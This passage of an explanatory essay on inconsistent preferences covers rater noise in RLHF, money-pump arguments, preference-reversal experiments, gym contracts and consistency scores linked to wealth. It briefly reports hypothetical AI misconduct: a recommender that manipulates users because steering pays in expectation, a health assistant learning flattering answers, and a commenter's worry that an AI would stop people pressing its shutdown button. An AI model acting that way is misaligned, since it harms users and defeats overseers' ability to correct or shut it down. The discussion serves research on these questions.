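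Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such effects in two sets of ratings. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, but scored a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71 per cent of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. Another rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers think this rater had no view of the reply to report.

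When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction instead of averaging out. The scale may explain part of the difference in scores, because a rater who gives almost every request 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

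The order in which raters see the answers is an easier problem, because it isn't part of either answer. Developers can vary the order at random or estimate its effect and subtract it. They can't remove the effect of wording in the same way, since every answer has to be worded. But they can ask the same people to score two wordings and check whether the scores differ. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing this with a small sample of items to keep the cost down.

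First impressions are harder to detect. Raters may work under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it's wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn to give the answers that patients find most comforting at the time, though they have no data on this. Suppose one answer brings a patient 5 units of comfort now and 4 units of benefit later, while another brings 2 now and 8 later. A present-biased patient with a β of 0.7 values them at 7.8 and 7.6 and picks the first. Without the extra discount, the totals are 9 and 10, so the second is better. Hiring more raters would not correct the error if they all judged the answers on first reading. The developer would have to ask some patients again after they had followed the advice.

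### Clicks and purchases

Social networks use people's past behaviour to decide which stories, adverts and contacts to show them. Under the usual rule, a click is evidence that someone values what they clicked on. Suppose a reader can choose between a piece of gossip and a long article, and opens the gossip seven times in ten. With α at 1, the rule gives the gossip a value that is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the article's. A network that always shows the item with the higher value will stop showing her long articles, and so will collect no more evidence that she sometimes wanted them.

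Her clicks can't show whether she prefers gossip or gives in to it, as Alice gave in at the doughnut shop. A list of articles she has saved for later would help, because it records what she planned to read, which can be compared with what she opens on the day. If she keeps saving articles and opening gossip instead, the network has the same kind of evidence of dynamic inconsistency as the Berkeley experiment provided. That evidence doesn't settle which choice the network should respect, since she may save articles because she likes to think of herself as someone who reads them.

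An algorithm that influences people can create the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an algorithm that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the product. The purchases are also consistent with the adverts having led people to act against their wants, which never changed.

The algorithm may gain by manipulating people even when it assigns a very low probability to their new behaviour reflecting a real want. Suppose honest recommendations are worth 10 to a user. Steering the user towards something that is easy to supply would be worth 100 if the user's new behaviour reflected a real want, which the algorithm would then satisfy, and 9.5 if it did not. If the algorithm gives the first case a probability of 1 per cent, the expected value of steering is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so it steers the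 user.

To identify such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann define an algorithm as overriding a person's goal when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that goal badly. The definition covers manipulative adverts if the designer has already settled what goal the person had before seeing them. But they also point out that an algorithm that leaves people to make their ordinary mistakes counts as overriding their goals, which would give it a reason to take over their decisions. They acknowledge that their definition does not yet capture the value of deciding for oneself.

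## Whether inconsistent people can be exploited

A planner has a better case for correcting people's inconsistencies if those inconsistencies leave them worse off. The usual argument that they do is the money pump, a series of swaps like the one that would leave the ornament shopper with her original box and less money. Philosophers ask whether such a pump would work on a sensible person, while experiments are needed to find out whether it has ever worked on a real one.

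### Pumping someone who can see ahead

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a dean in 1955 who has three contracts to offer a new recruit. She holds the one for a full professorship at $5,000, but she prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

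This works only if the recruit accepts each swap without thinking about the next. Suppose she knows that the dean will offer exactly these three swaps and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can see that once she holds the associate contract, she will pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her in her original job, $60 poorer, and she would rather remain an assistant professor. So she accepts the first swap and refuses the second, and has paid $20 for a job she prefers to her original one.

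Gustafsson therefore redesigns the pump for people who look ahead. The dean now makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

If the recruit reached the third offer, she would accept it, because she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore make her an assistant professor. She would rather be an associate professor, so she would accept the second offer. That means refusing the first offer would make her an associate professor, and she would rather pay $20 to stay a full professor. She pays, though she could have kept her contract for free by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson can make someone like her pay more than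 a million dollars.

In his view, circular preferences are irrational if there is even one possible situation in which they would force someone to pay for something they could have kept. He does not claim that such preferences are likely to harm anyone. He thinks that whether someone is rational can't depend on which offers they happen to get.

### An apple, an orange and ten cents

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose someone with an apple cannot rank it against an orange, and adding 10 cents to either would not change that. A trader offers her the orange for the apple, then offers the apple back for the orange and 10 cents. Neither swap goes against her preferences, and if she accepts both, she has paid 10 cents for her own apple. But her preferences also allow her to refuse the second swap, in which case the trader has only exchanged an orange for an apple.

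Gustafsson wants to turn this into a pump that works every time, so he first asks which of her two choices was the mistake. He thinks it was the first, which exposed her to a result worse than keeping the apple and offered her nothing better. The second was not a mistake, in his view, because by then the apple was gone and she did not prefer the orange to what she took. He concludes that a rational person avoids any choice that could leave them worse off but could not leave them better off.

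A cautious person would refuse the first swap. But Gustafsson shows that the precaution itself makes her exploitable. Suppose the trader makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay 10 cents and keep the apple.
2. Pay 20 cents and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay 10 cents.

At the fourth offer, she can't rank the two results, so she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the third offer, she might end up paying 10 cents for an orange she could have had for nothing, and she can't get anything she prefers to the orange. She would therefore accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, she would be choosing between the orange and the apple less 20 cents. She can't rank these either, so she might choose either one. If she refuses the first offer, she might lose 20 cents instead of 10, and she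 can't get anything she prefers. So she accepts the first offer and pays 10 cents, though she could have kept the apple for nothing.

Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He adds that people can meet this requirement without having an opinion about every pair of options in advance. They need only a way to rank a pair when they have to compare it, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having stored the answer.

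### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that people with preference gaps can escape all such pumps by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who gave up the apple for the orange will refuse to buy the apple back for 10 cents. In the series of four offers, refusing the first rules out the second, and refusing the third rules out the fourth. She can safely refuse to pay because she will still end up with the apple or the orange, at no cost.

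The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance. Suppose she gives up the apple for a choice between two other things, and the rule forbids one of them because it is worse than the apple. Obeying the rule would go against her preferences only if she liked the remaining option less than the forbidden one. But then, by transitivity, both would be worse than the apple, and she would have kept it if she had looked ahead.

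The recruit with circular preferences cannot protect herself this way. She could resolve to refuse all three of the dean's offers, but at the third she would have to turn down a job she prefers to her own.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still available should guide a choice, so once the apple has gone, the fact that she could have kept it is a sunk cost. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this as the assumption that all his pumps share. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice because people who dwell on them choose options they like less. Thornley's rule does not have that effect, because it applies only when her preferences leave the choice open. She needs some way of settling such choices anyway, and a rule that prevents avoidable losses seems better than tossing a coin.

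Gustafsson could still say that nothing the chooser cares about favours the orange when her only options are the orange and the cheaper apple. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that she must lose money. van Hees and colleagues similarly argue that small-improvement arguments for incomplete preferences need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

### Whether the rule fills the gap

A different objection is that anyone who follows Thornley's rule ends up with complete preferences. Someone who takes the orange and then refuses the apple minus 10 cents behaves like someone who preferred the orange. The rule leaves her fewer choices as she turns down more options.

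In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead people to follow plans that are worse than others open to them. Wentworth had once thought that a person who keeps whichever pizza they already have, anchovy or mushroom, does themselves no harm. But someone who gives up what they have only for something they prefer will refuse to swap an apple for an orange, even if they could then swap the orange for an apple and 10 cents. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to decide in advance which swaps to accept, which in effect completes the person's preferences.

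Someone who foresees both offers doesn't need that remedy. She can take the orange because it leads to an apple and 10 cents. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves more generally that a person who compares whole plans, and never ends up with something worse than an option they passed up, avoids every foreseeable loss without acting against their preferences.

The article also argues that such a person's preferences remain incomplete. It compares the person to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could equally have gone to the water. Unforeseen offers can close some gaps in a person's preferences, but not all. Suppose someone can rank any two fruits and any two books, but no fruit against any book. However many offers they meet, the choice between the best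 fruit and the best book remains unsettled.

A reader commenting on the article objects that this only moves the completion to the start, because once the person has picked a plan, they act as if their preferences were complete. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley proposes designing AI systems with preference gaps so that they will shut down willingly when someone presses a button. The commenter fears that a system that had picked a plan in which nobody presses the button would try to stop anyone from pressing it.

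The small-improvement test suggests that the gap partly remains. After choosing the orange over the apple, she will refuse to swap it for the apple minus 10 cents, but she may accept or refuse the apple plus 10 cents, because it is no worse than anything she turned down. She would refuse it if she had preferred the orange by more than a few cents, and accept it if she had been indifferent.

Her choices within one series will look like those of someone with a ranking, as the objection says, but that apparent ranking depends on the order of the offers. If the trader had started by asking her to choose between the orange and the apple less 10 cents, she might have taken the apple. A planner who saw only the later refusal would wrongly record that she prefers oranges. Someone can therefore choose consistently throughout a series and be impossible to exploit without having a complete ranking for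 a planner to discover.

### What happened when people traded

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that anyone had become a money pump. None of the 107 articles they found on the subject described a person who kept losing money through circular choices between three or more options.

They then looked at preference reversals, which are also open to exploitation. The classic example uses two gambles:

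| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | 35 in 36, to win $4 | 1 in 36, to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier gamble | 11 in 36, to win $16 | 25 in 36, to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people would rather play the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the safer gamble at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader sells her the riskier gamble for $5, exchanges it for the safer one, which she prefers, and then buys that back for $3. She now has no gamble and $2 less. The first step may fail, however, because $5 was the lowest price at which she would sell the riskier gamble, and she might not pay that much to buy it.

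Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals or the rule that reversals break, but only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In all four, traders in the laboratory exploited participants who reversed their preferences. In the experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), people reversed their preferences 33 per cent of the time at first, about half as often after three rounds, and less than 5 per cent of the time after nine. Chu and Chu (1990) counted 55 reversals in one group before trading and one after three trades. In another group, where they allowed at most two trades, the number fell from 39 to 5. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only 2 of their 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

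The oldest of the four, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), is the exception. Participants reversed their preferences as often as before, but each reversal cost them 39 per cent less on average.

These experiments show that people can lose money through inconsistency, and that most soon stop. Their losses were unusually easy to notice because they lost money on the same kind of trade several times in a row. The results are less clear in experiments without a trader. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals fell substantially over five rounds of an auction, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no fall over six rounds with real money.

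Experience does not always reveal a settled preference either. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common: people chose the riskier gamble but priced the safer one higher. They attribute this to a feature of their procedure. A planner who prices public services by survey has even less reason to expect settled answers, because respondents never see what they would lose by answering inconsistently.

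### Framing, menus and changing plans

Evidence about the other kinds of inconsistency is thinner. Arkes and colleagues checked hundreds of publications on framing and found only one group of studies that even indirectly measured whether framing left people worse off. In these studies, people negotiated over terms that the experimenters described as possible gains or possible losses. Describing the terms as gains usually produced more agreements, which could raise the grades of business students who took part as coursework. But describing them as losses sometimes led to higher combined profits, so it isn't clear which description was worse for the negotiators.

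Arkes and colleagues looked for examples of menu effects harming people and found none in the 200 publications their search produced. They also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers, asking for cases in which inconsistency had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke a basic rule of probability.

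They did not search for the costs of dynamic inconsistency, but they describe a study in which it seemed to pay. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Those who broke the standard conditions on choices over time and choices under risk earned more on average than those who obeyed them, even after allowing for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. The payments measured success only in the experiment, and did not include the effects of late tax returns or neglected pensions, which are the usual reasons for worrying about present bias. Finding out whether consistent people end up richer would require records of their wealth.

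Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have tested for them, found nothing and been unable to publish, so the number of articles can be misleading. The 1,032 articles on preference reversals that did not test for a cost are not evidence either way, and in all four that did, people lost money before they adapted. If anything, the literature gives more reason to doubt that people would keep losing money this way than to think inconsistency has no cost.

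These searches also looked mainly for harm to the inconsistent person, but inconsistency can harm other people. The lawyers and law students who judged rape cases convicted more often when the DNA evidence was presented as conditional probabilities. This did not harm them, but it could have sent defendants to prison. Arkes and colleagues use this case to argue that courts should always present such evidence in the same transparent way, so that defendants are treated equally. A planner's inconsistency can also harm others, for example when a health authority's choice of policy depends on how its survey is worded.

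### Profiting without a pump

A firm can profit from its customers' inconsistency without leading them through a cycle of trades. It can sell them a single contract that suits plans they won't keep. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a contract with a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average, each of them gave up savings of $600 over their membership.

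At these prices, a $70 fee is worth paying only for someone who goes at least seven times a month. Present bias is one possible explanation for the gap between seven visits and four, since members may sign up expecting to go often and then stay at home on the day. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the members were probably overconfident about either their future self-control or how efficiently they would handle tasks such as cancelling.

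A member who knew about their own present bias might choose the flat fee because it makes each extra visit free, which removes one reason to stay at home. This could explain why some people pay more per visit, but it fits poorly with the behaviour of members on monthly contracts. They paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a full year. If they had expected to stay that long, they would have had little reason to pay for the right to leave.

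The health clubs can profit even if no member makes a visibly inconsistent choice. A planner who saw only the contracts would infer that members wanted to exercise at least seven times a month, and might build more gyms. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn against inferring what people want from their contracts by assuming that they keep to their plans.

The members also lacked the feedback that helped participants in the trading experiments. A monthly bill shows the fee, but members can calculate the price per visit only if they remember how often they went. Experience may therefore correct a costly inconsistency in one setting but not in another.

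### When better decisions are less consistent

Arkes and colleagues think researchers should judge decisions by how well they work in the environment where people make them, a standard they call ecological rationality. By this standard, consistency matters only when it helps someone achieve a goal. It helps males of one fish species, which watch their rivals fight in pairs and use transitive reasoning to work out which would beat which. A male that got this wrong could attack a stronger fish and be badly hurt.

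Arkes and colleagues describe a model in which an animal's best choices form a cycle. The animal is choosing where to feed in winter, when it could starve or meet a predator. At most levels of stored energy, it is most likely to survive if it chooses the second feeding place over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third. The cycle does the animal no harm because nobody charges it for switching places.

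The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, argues that people with limited time and attention often have to accept some inconsistency to make better decisions. Suppose a buyer is choosing between three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car, and considers safety only if the prices are equal, will never choose in a circle, but would give up three stars of safety to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences of less than $1,000 and chooses the safer car in those cases. But this buyer can choose in a circle. Suppose car A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and each costs less than $1,000 more than the next. The buyer chooses A over B and B over C, but if A costs $1,200 more than C, the buyer chooses C over A.

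The improved rule can also produce a menu effect. In Thorstad's full paper, *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the buyer eliminates every car that does too badly on price before looking at safety. With all three cars on sale, the price test removes A, and the buyer then takes B because it is safer than C. Adding C, which the buyer doesn't want, changes the choice from A to B.

A buyer could avoid both problems by putting a price on safety. If each star is worth $500, subtracting the value of the stars from the price gives $17,000 for A, $17,350 for B and $17,300 for C. The buyer then ranks A first, C second and B third, whichever cars are on sale. Thorstad replies that people often can't consider everything relevant to a decision. This reply is weak when the choice involves three cars and two features, but stronger when someone is comparing dozens of cars on many features. He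 claims only that accuracy and consistency often conflict.

Using more than one method of choosing can have the same effect. In another of Thorstad's examples, a shopper compares two cereals carefully and picks the muesli, then buys it every week out of habit. The boxes gradually shrink and the price rises. Eventually the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola, though neither cereal has changed since the week before. Someone who used a quick rule every week, such as always buying the better-quality cereal, would be more consistent but would keep paying for the shrinking boxes.

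Thorstad also argues that more complex thinking creates more opportunities for inconsistency, which would explain why researchers find it more often in humans than in simpler creatures. The evidence for that pattern is mixed, since researchers have reported the decoy effect even in slime moulds and have spent far more time looking for inconsistency in people.

Consistent beliefs are not always accurate either. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, that measured how consistent their beliefs about prostate cancer screening were and how well those beliefs matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is one study of one medical test, but it illustrates why a planner should not assume that people who answer consistently are well informed.

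Even someone who wanted to be fully consistent might not have the time. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each of them, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs. Checking one pair per second would take about 156 eight-hour days (Arkes and colleagues say over six years, apparently by mistake). Gustafsson's calculator partly solves this problem for preferences, because a person who values every option by one fixed formula doesn't need to check pairs. But the formula has to include everything that matters to them, and working that out takes effort, which is why the car buyer used a shortcut.

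A planner who made people more consistent could therefore leave them worse off, by pushing them towards simple rules that ignore safety or rising prices. Planners would do better to look for actual losses and show them to the people who bear them. For example, they could require gyms to print the cost per visit on each monthly bill, giving members some of the feedback that participants in the trading experiments had.

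## A household panel tested for consistent spending

The CentERpanel, a Dutch online survey, lets researchers look for losses outside the laboratory because it provides records of both what people choose and what they own. It covers over 2,000 households, selected to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, and asks them every year about their savings, debts and property. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested how consistently 1,182 adult members choose, and compared their scores with their income, education and wealth. (Syngjoo Choi is not the Choi who studied pension plans.) They found that consistent people were richer, which seems to conflict with the evidence that inconsistency costs people little.

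### Twenty-five budgets

In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one. After each round, the computer picked one account with equal probability but did not reveal which. After the last round, it picked one round at random for payment. Participants received 25 cents for every point they had put in that round's chosen account and nothing for points in the other. Putting the same number of points in both accounts was therefore safe, while favouring the cheaper account gave a higher average payment but more risk.

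The rate at which participants could trade red points for blue ones changed from round to round. On one line in the instructions, a participant could choose 20 blue points and 41 red ones, 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, or any combination in between. Moving from the first combination to the second adds 35.4 blue points and removes 23.4 red ones, or about one and a half blue points gained for each red point given up. A participant could earn at most 100 points, or €25, in any round.

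### The consistency score

Suppose someone buys two goods. At prices of 1 and 2, they buy 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. At prices of 2 and 1, they buy 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. Both times they spend 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8, so no utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases.

Economists measure how serious the contradiction is by supposing that the person had less to spend. If each budget shrinks to 90 per cent, the person has 9 to spend and could still have bought the other bundle with money left over, so the contradiction remains. At 80 per cent they have 8, nothing is left over, and the contradiction vanishes. The score, called the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest share of each budget at which every contradiction vanishes, here 0.8. Someone whose choices contain no contradictions scores 1.

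Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what a score on Afriat's index means in terms of money. If someone scores 0.9, there is a utility function under which they never overspent by more than about 10 per cent for the satisfaction they got. But under every utility function, they overspent by nearly that much at least once. The score therefore depends on a person's worst purchases, and a single bad one can lower it more than many slightly bad ones.

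### How the panel scored

The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a participant's contradictions. In an online appendix, Choi and colleagues report that 23 per cent of participants had no contradictions at all and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested. They also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, to check that the test could detect inconsistency.

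| | Average score | One in ten scored this or less |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.881 | 0.676 |
| Aged 16 to 34 | 0.920 | 0.734 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.843 | 0.595 |
| Low education | 0.863 | 0.665 |
| High education | 0.899 | 0.686 |
| Household income under €2,500 a month | 0.856 | 0.617 |
| Household income of €5,000 or more a month | 0.901 | 0.729 |
| Simulated random choosers | 0.659 | |

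Some of these groups overlap, since older people are more likely to have left school early. When Choi and colleagues allowed for this, people over 65 scored 0.051 lower than the youngest group, the poorest households 0.033 lower than the richest, people with little education 0.026 lower than those with the most, and women 0.024 lower than men. But all the characteristics together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores, so a planner can tell little about how consistent someone is from their age, sex, schooling and income.

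### Consistency and wealth

Choi and colleagues then looked at the person who managed each household's finances. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher (about 0.14) was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, excluding pensions, after accounting for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. Across several versions of the analysis in the 2014 journal article, the figure ranged from 15 to 19 per cent.

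That range understates the uncertainty, because the margin of error around the 18 per cent runs from about 3 to 33 per cent. When Choi and colleagues measured wealth in euros instead of percentages, the difference was roughly €14,000 and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they used a different index of consistency, devised by Varian, the difference was about 12 per cent and also missed the threshold.

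The link hardly changed when Choi and colleagues controlled for the household's income in earlier years and the person's attitude to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. If the score were only a proxy for these factors, controlling for them should have weakened the link.

The inconsistent choices in the test can't have made anyone poor, since 12 per cent of the largest possible payment is €3. The link between the score and wealth matters only if the score reflects an ability that people also use in larger decisions. Choi and colleagues think it does, and housing may be one of those decisions. A score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of owning a home that was 4.7 percentage points higher, and Dutch tax law strongly favoured home ownership. However, parents who help with a deposit make their children homeowners and richer, and none of the controls measured gifts or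 inheritances.

### Whether money makes people consistent

Households had built up most of their wealth before anyone took the test, so wealth could have affected how consistently they chose. People with investments get practice at dividing money between risky assets, the same task as in the test. Poverty might also leave people too worried or distracted to choose well.

Experiments give little support to the second idea, at least for short periods. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) tested low-income Americans just before or just after payday and found no difference in the quality of their choices. In another experiment, participants memorised a number while doing an allocation task like the Dutch one. This made them worse at reasoning problems but had no detectable effect on their consistency, although the sample was large enough to reveal a small effect. People tested at an hour that didn't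 suit their body clock were sleepier but no less consistent. These experiments don't rule out an effect of decades of poverty or decades of managing money.

Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, studied 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcode of everything they bought in 2015 and answered questions about their stress, anxiety and self-control. Households that reported stress or anxiety scored higher for consistency than others in similar circumstances. Crawford and Pless suggest that worry makes people pay more attention to prices, though they can't tell from their data which causes which.

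The average Danish score was only 0.51. By Polisson and Quah's account, a household with that score could have saved about half of its spending on at least one of its shopping days (129 on average). It might have wasted little on the other days, so Crawford and Pless's conclusion that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget doesn't follow.

Even that may overstate the waste. Suppose a household runs out of soap on Monday and buys some for 5, when paper towels cost 4. On Friday it runs out of paper towels and buys some for 5, when soap costs 4. It scores 0.8, though it bought exactly what it needed. Crawford and Pless argue that their method allows for such shopping because a household may aim for a different level of satisfaction each day, but allowing for different levels doesn't remove the contradiction here.

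The data also lacked 98 per cent of the prices the test requires, because a household's records show a product's price only on the days the household bought it. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a random draw from the prices they had observed for that product, and averaged the scores over 1,000 sets of draws. Earlier studies avoided most of the gaps by adding up each household's purchases by month, and found average scores of 0.97 and 0.99. Monthly totals reduce the soap problem but can hide real mistakes, so the true figure for grocery shopping could be almost anywhere between these extremes.

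### Ability as a common cause

People who are good with numbers may score well on consistency and also earn, save and invest well. Choi and colleagues had some data on this, because 467 of their participants had taken a three-question test of whether people check an intuitive answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the participant has to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though most people first think of 10.

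Answers to these questions were only weakly correlated with consistency (0.19). Each extra correct answer went with about 12 per cent more wealth. Allowing for the answers reduced the wealth difference associated with consistency only slightly, from about 18 to 16 per cent. But three questions measure general ability crudely, and a longer test might have explained more of the link.

If ability causes both consistency and wealth, the consistency score can still be a useful measure of competence. But a planner who made people more consistent wouldn't necessarily make them richer, any more than teaching them the answer to the bat question would. None of these studies raised people's consistency and then tracked their wealth.

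### Perfect scores from poor rules

Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the price, scores 1 because their choices fit a utility function that counts only blue points. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so in many rounds this person chose the more expensive account when the cheaper one offered the same chance of winning. About 2.5 per cent of participants nearly always put everything in one account.

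To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each one, with the colours and prices swapped. In the example with two goods, suppose the goods are points in the two accounts, and the person makes only the first purchase, 2 blue and 4 red points at prices of 1 and 2. A single purchase can't be inconsistent, so the score is 1. Its mirror image is the second purchase, 4 blue and 2 red at prices of 2 and 1. With both included, the score falls to 0.8, because the person could have had the same gamble, an even chance of 2 or 4 points, for 8 instead of 10.

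With the mirror images included, the panel's average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Many people therefore chose fairly consistently but still took some plainly bad gambles. The stricter score did not help predict wealth once Choi and colleagues controlled for the ordinary one. They suggest that the stricter score measures the same ability with more noise. But if the ordinary score predicts wealth because it measures financial competence, we might expect a measure that also catches bad gambles to add something. The estimate is too imprecise to settle this.

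A sensible-looking rule can also mislead a planner. A participant who wants to finish quickly might put equal numbers of points in both accounts every time. These choices also score 1 and pass the mirror test. The planner would wrongly infer an extreme dislike of risk and keep the person's savings in cash. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, cite evidence that people whose choices fit a utility function often follow simple rules of this kind.

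### From the test to the supermarket

If the score measures a general ability, someone who does well in an experiment should also do well when shopping. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They scored each customer on 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment and on real monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 and 0.946, but the two scores were uncorrelated.

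A second experiment, with 302 other customers, compared three kinds of choice in the same setting. Consistency scores for dividing money between risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with those for dividing money between oneself and a stranger, and at 0.31 with those for choosing between ham and tomatoes. So the ability to choose consistently may be partly general, but it doesn't seem to carry over from experiments to shops.

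Noise could explain part of this. Nitsch (2022) reports low reliability for measures of this kind in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total, so the same person often scores differently when retested. In the Chinese supermarkets, scores from one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from another pair. Shopping scores this unstable could hardly match experimental results closely, even if both depended on the same ability.

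If a person's score depends partly on luck unrelated to their wealth, the measured link between scores and wealth will be weaker than the true one. Noise in the test is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the Dutch result, but it does make a single score a poor basis for judging any one person.

### When one utility function is close enough

A planner who wants to represent someone by a single utility function should first check that their choices are more consistent than random ones. A high consistency score isn't enough, because some sets of budgets offer few chances to contradict oneself. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending patterns among that person's budgets 10,000 times and compared the shuffled scores with the real one. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people scored higher than at least 95 per cent of their shuffled versions. In the supermarket, only 23 per cent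 of the same people did, even though the average score was slightly higher. For most of these people, a planner could reasonably fit a utility function to their choices between risky accounts, but not to their purchases of meat and vegetables.

For people who pass, the score indicates how fine a distinction the planner can draw. A score of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks everything the person chose above anything more than 5 per cent cheaper. The planner can use that function to compare options that differ by 20 per cent in cost, but should not rely on it when they differ by 2 per cent. Polisson and Quah mention a related interpretation, in which the score reflects how well someone can tell similar bundles apart. A person who scores below 1 may then be like the coffee drinker who can't taste one more grain of sugar.

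The planner also has to use the right kind of function. The score allows any utility function, but financial advisers and economists usually assume expected utility. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2023) reanalysed the Dutch data and two other experiments with over 1,000 participants each, and found many people who scored close to 1 but were far from maximising expected utility. An adviser who estimated their attitude to risk in the usual way would be fitting the wrong model to consistent choices. The same economists had found a similar pattern among students and a general American sample in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019). When prices changed, most participants adjusted their choices in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not by the amount it predicts.

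A single utility function is a poor approximation for the tenth of the Dutch panel who scored 0.676 or less, which is about what random choice produces. Among people over 65, a tenth scored 0.595 or less. A low score on 25 unfamiliar questions gives a planner weak grounds for overruling these people, even though they may be the ones it is most tempted to overrule. They might do better on another day or with a decision they know well. A pension provider with such a customer could repeat the questions in a simpler form, using the funds it offers. If the answers still conflicted, it could show the customer the cheaper way to get the same gamble and ask which they wanted.
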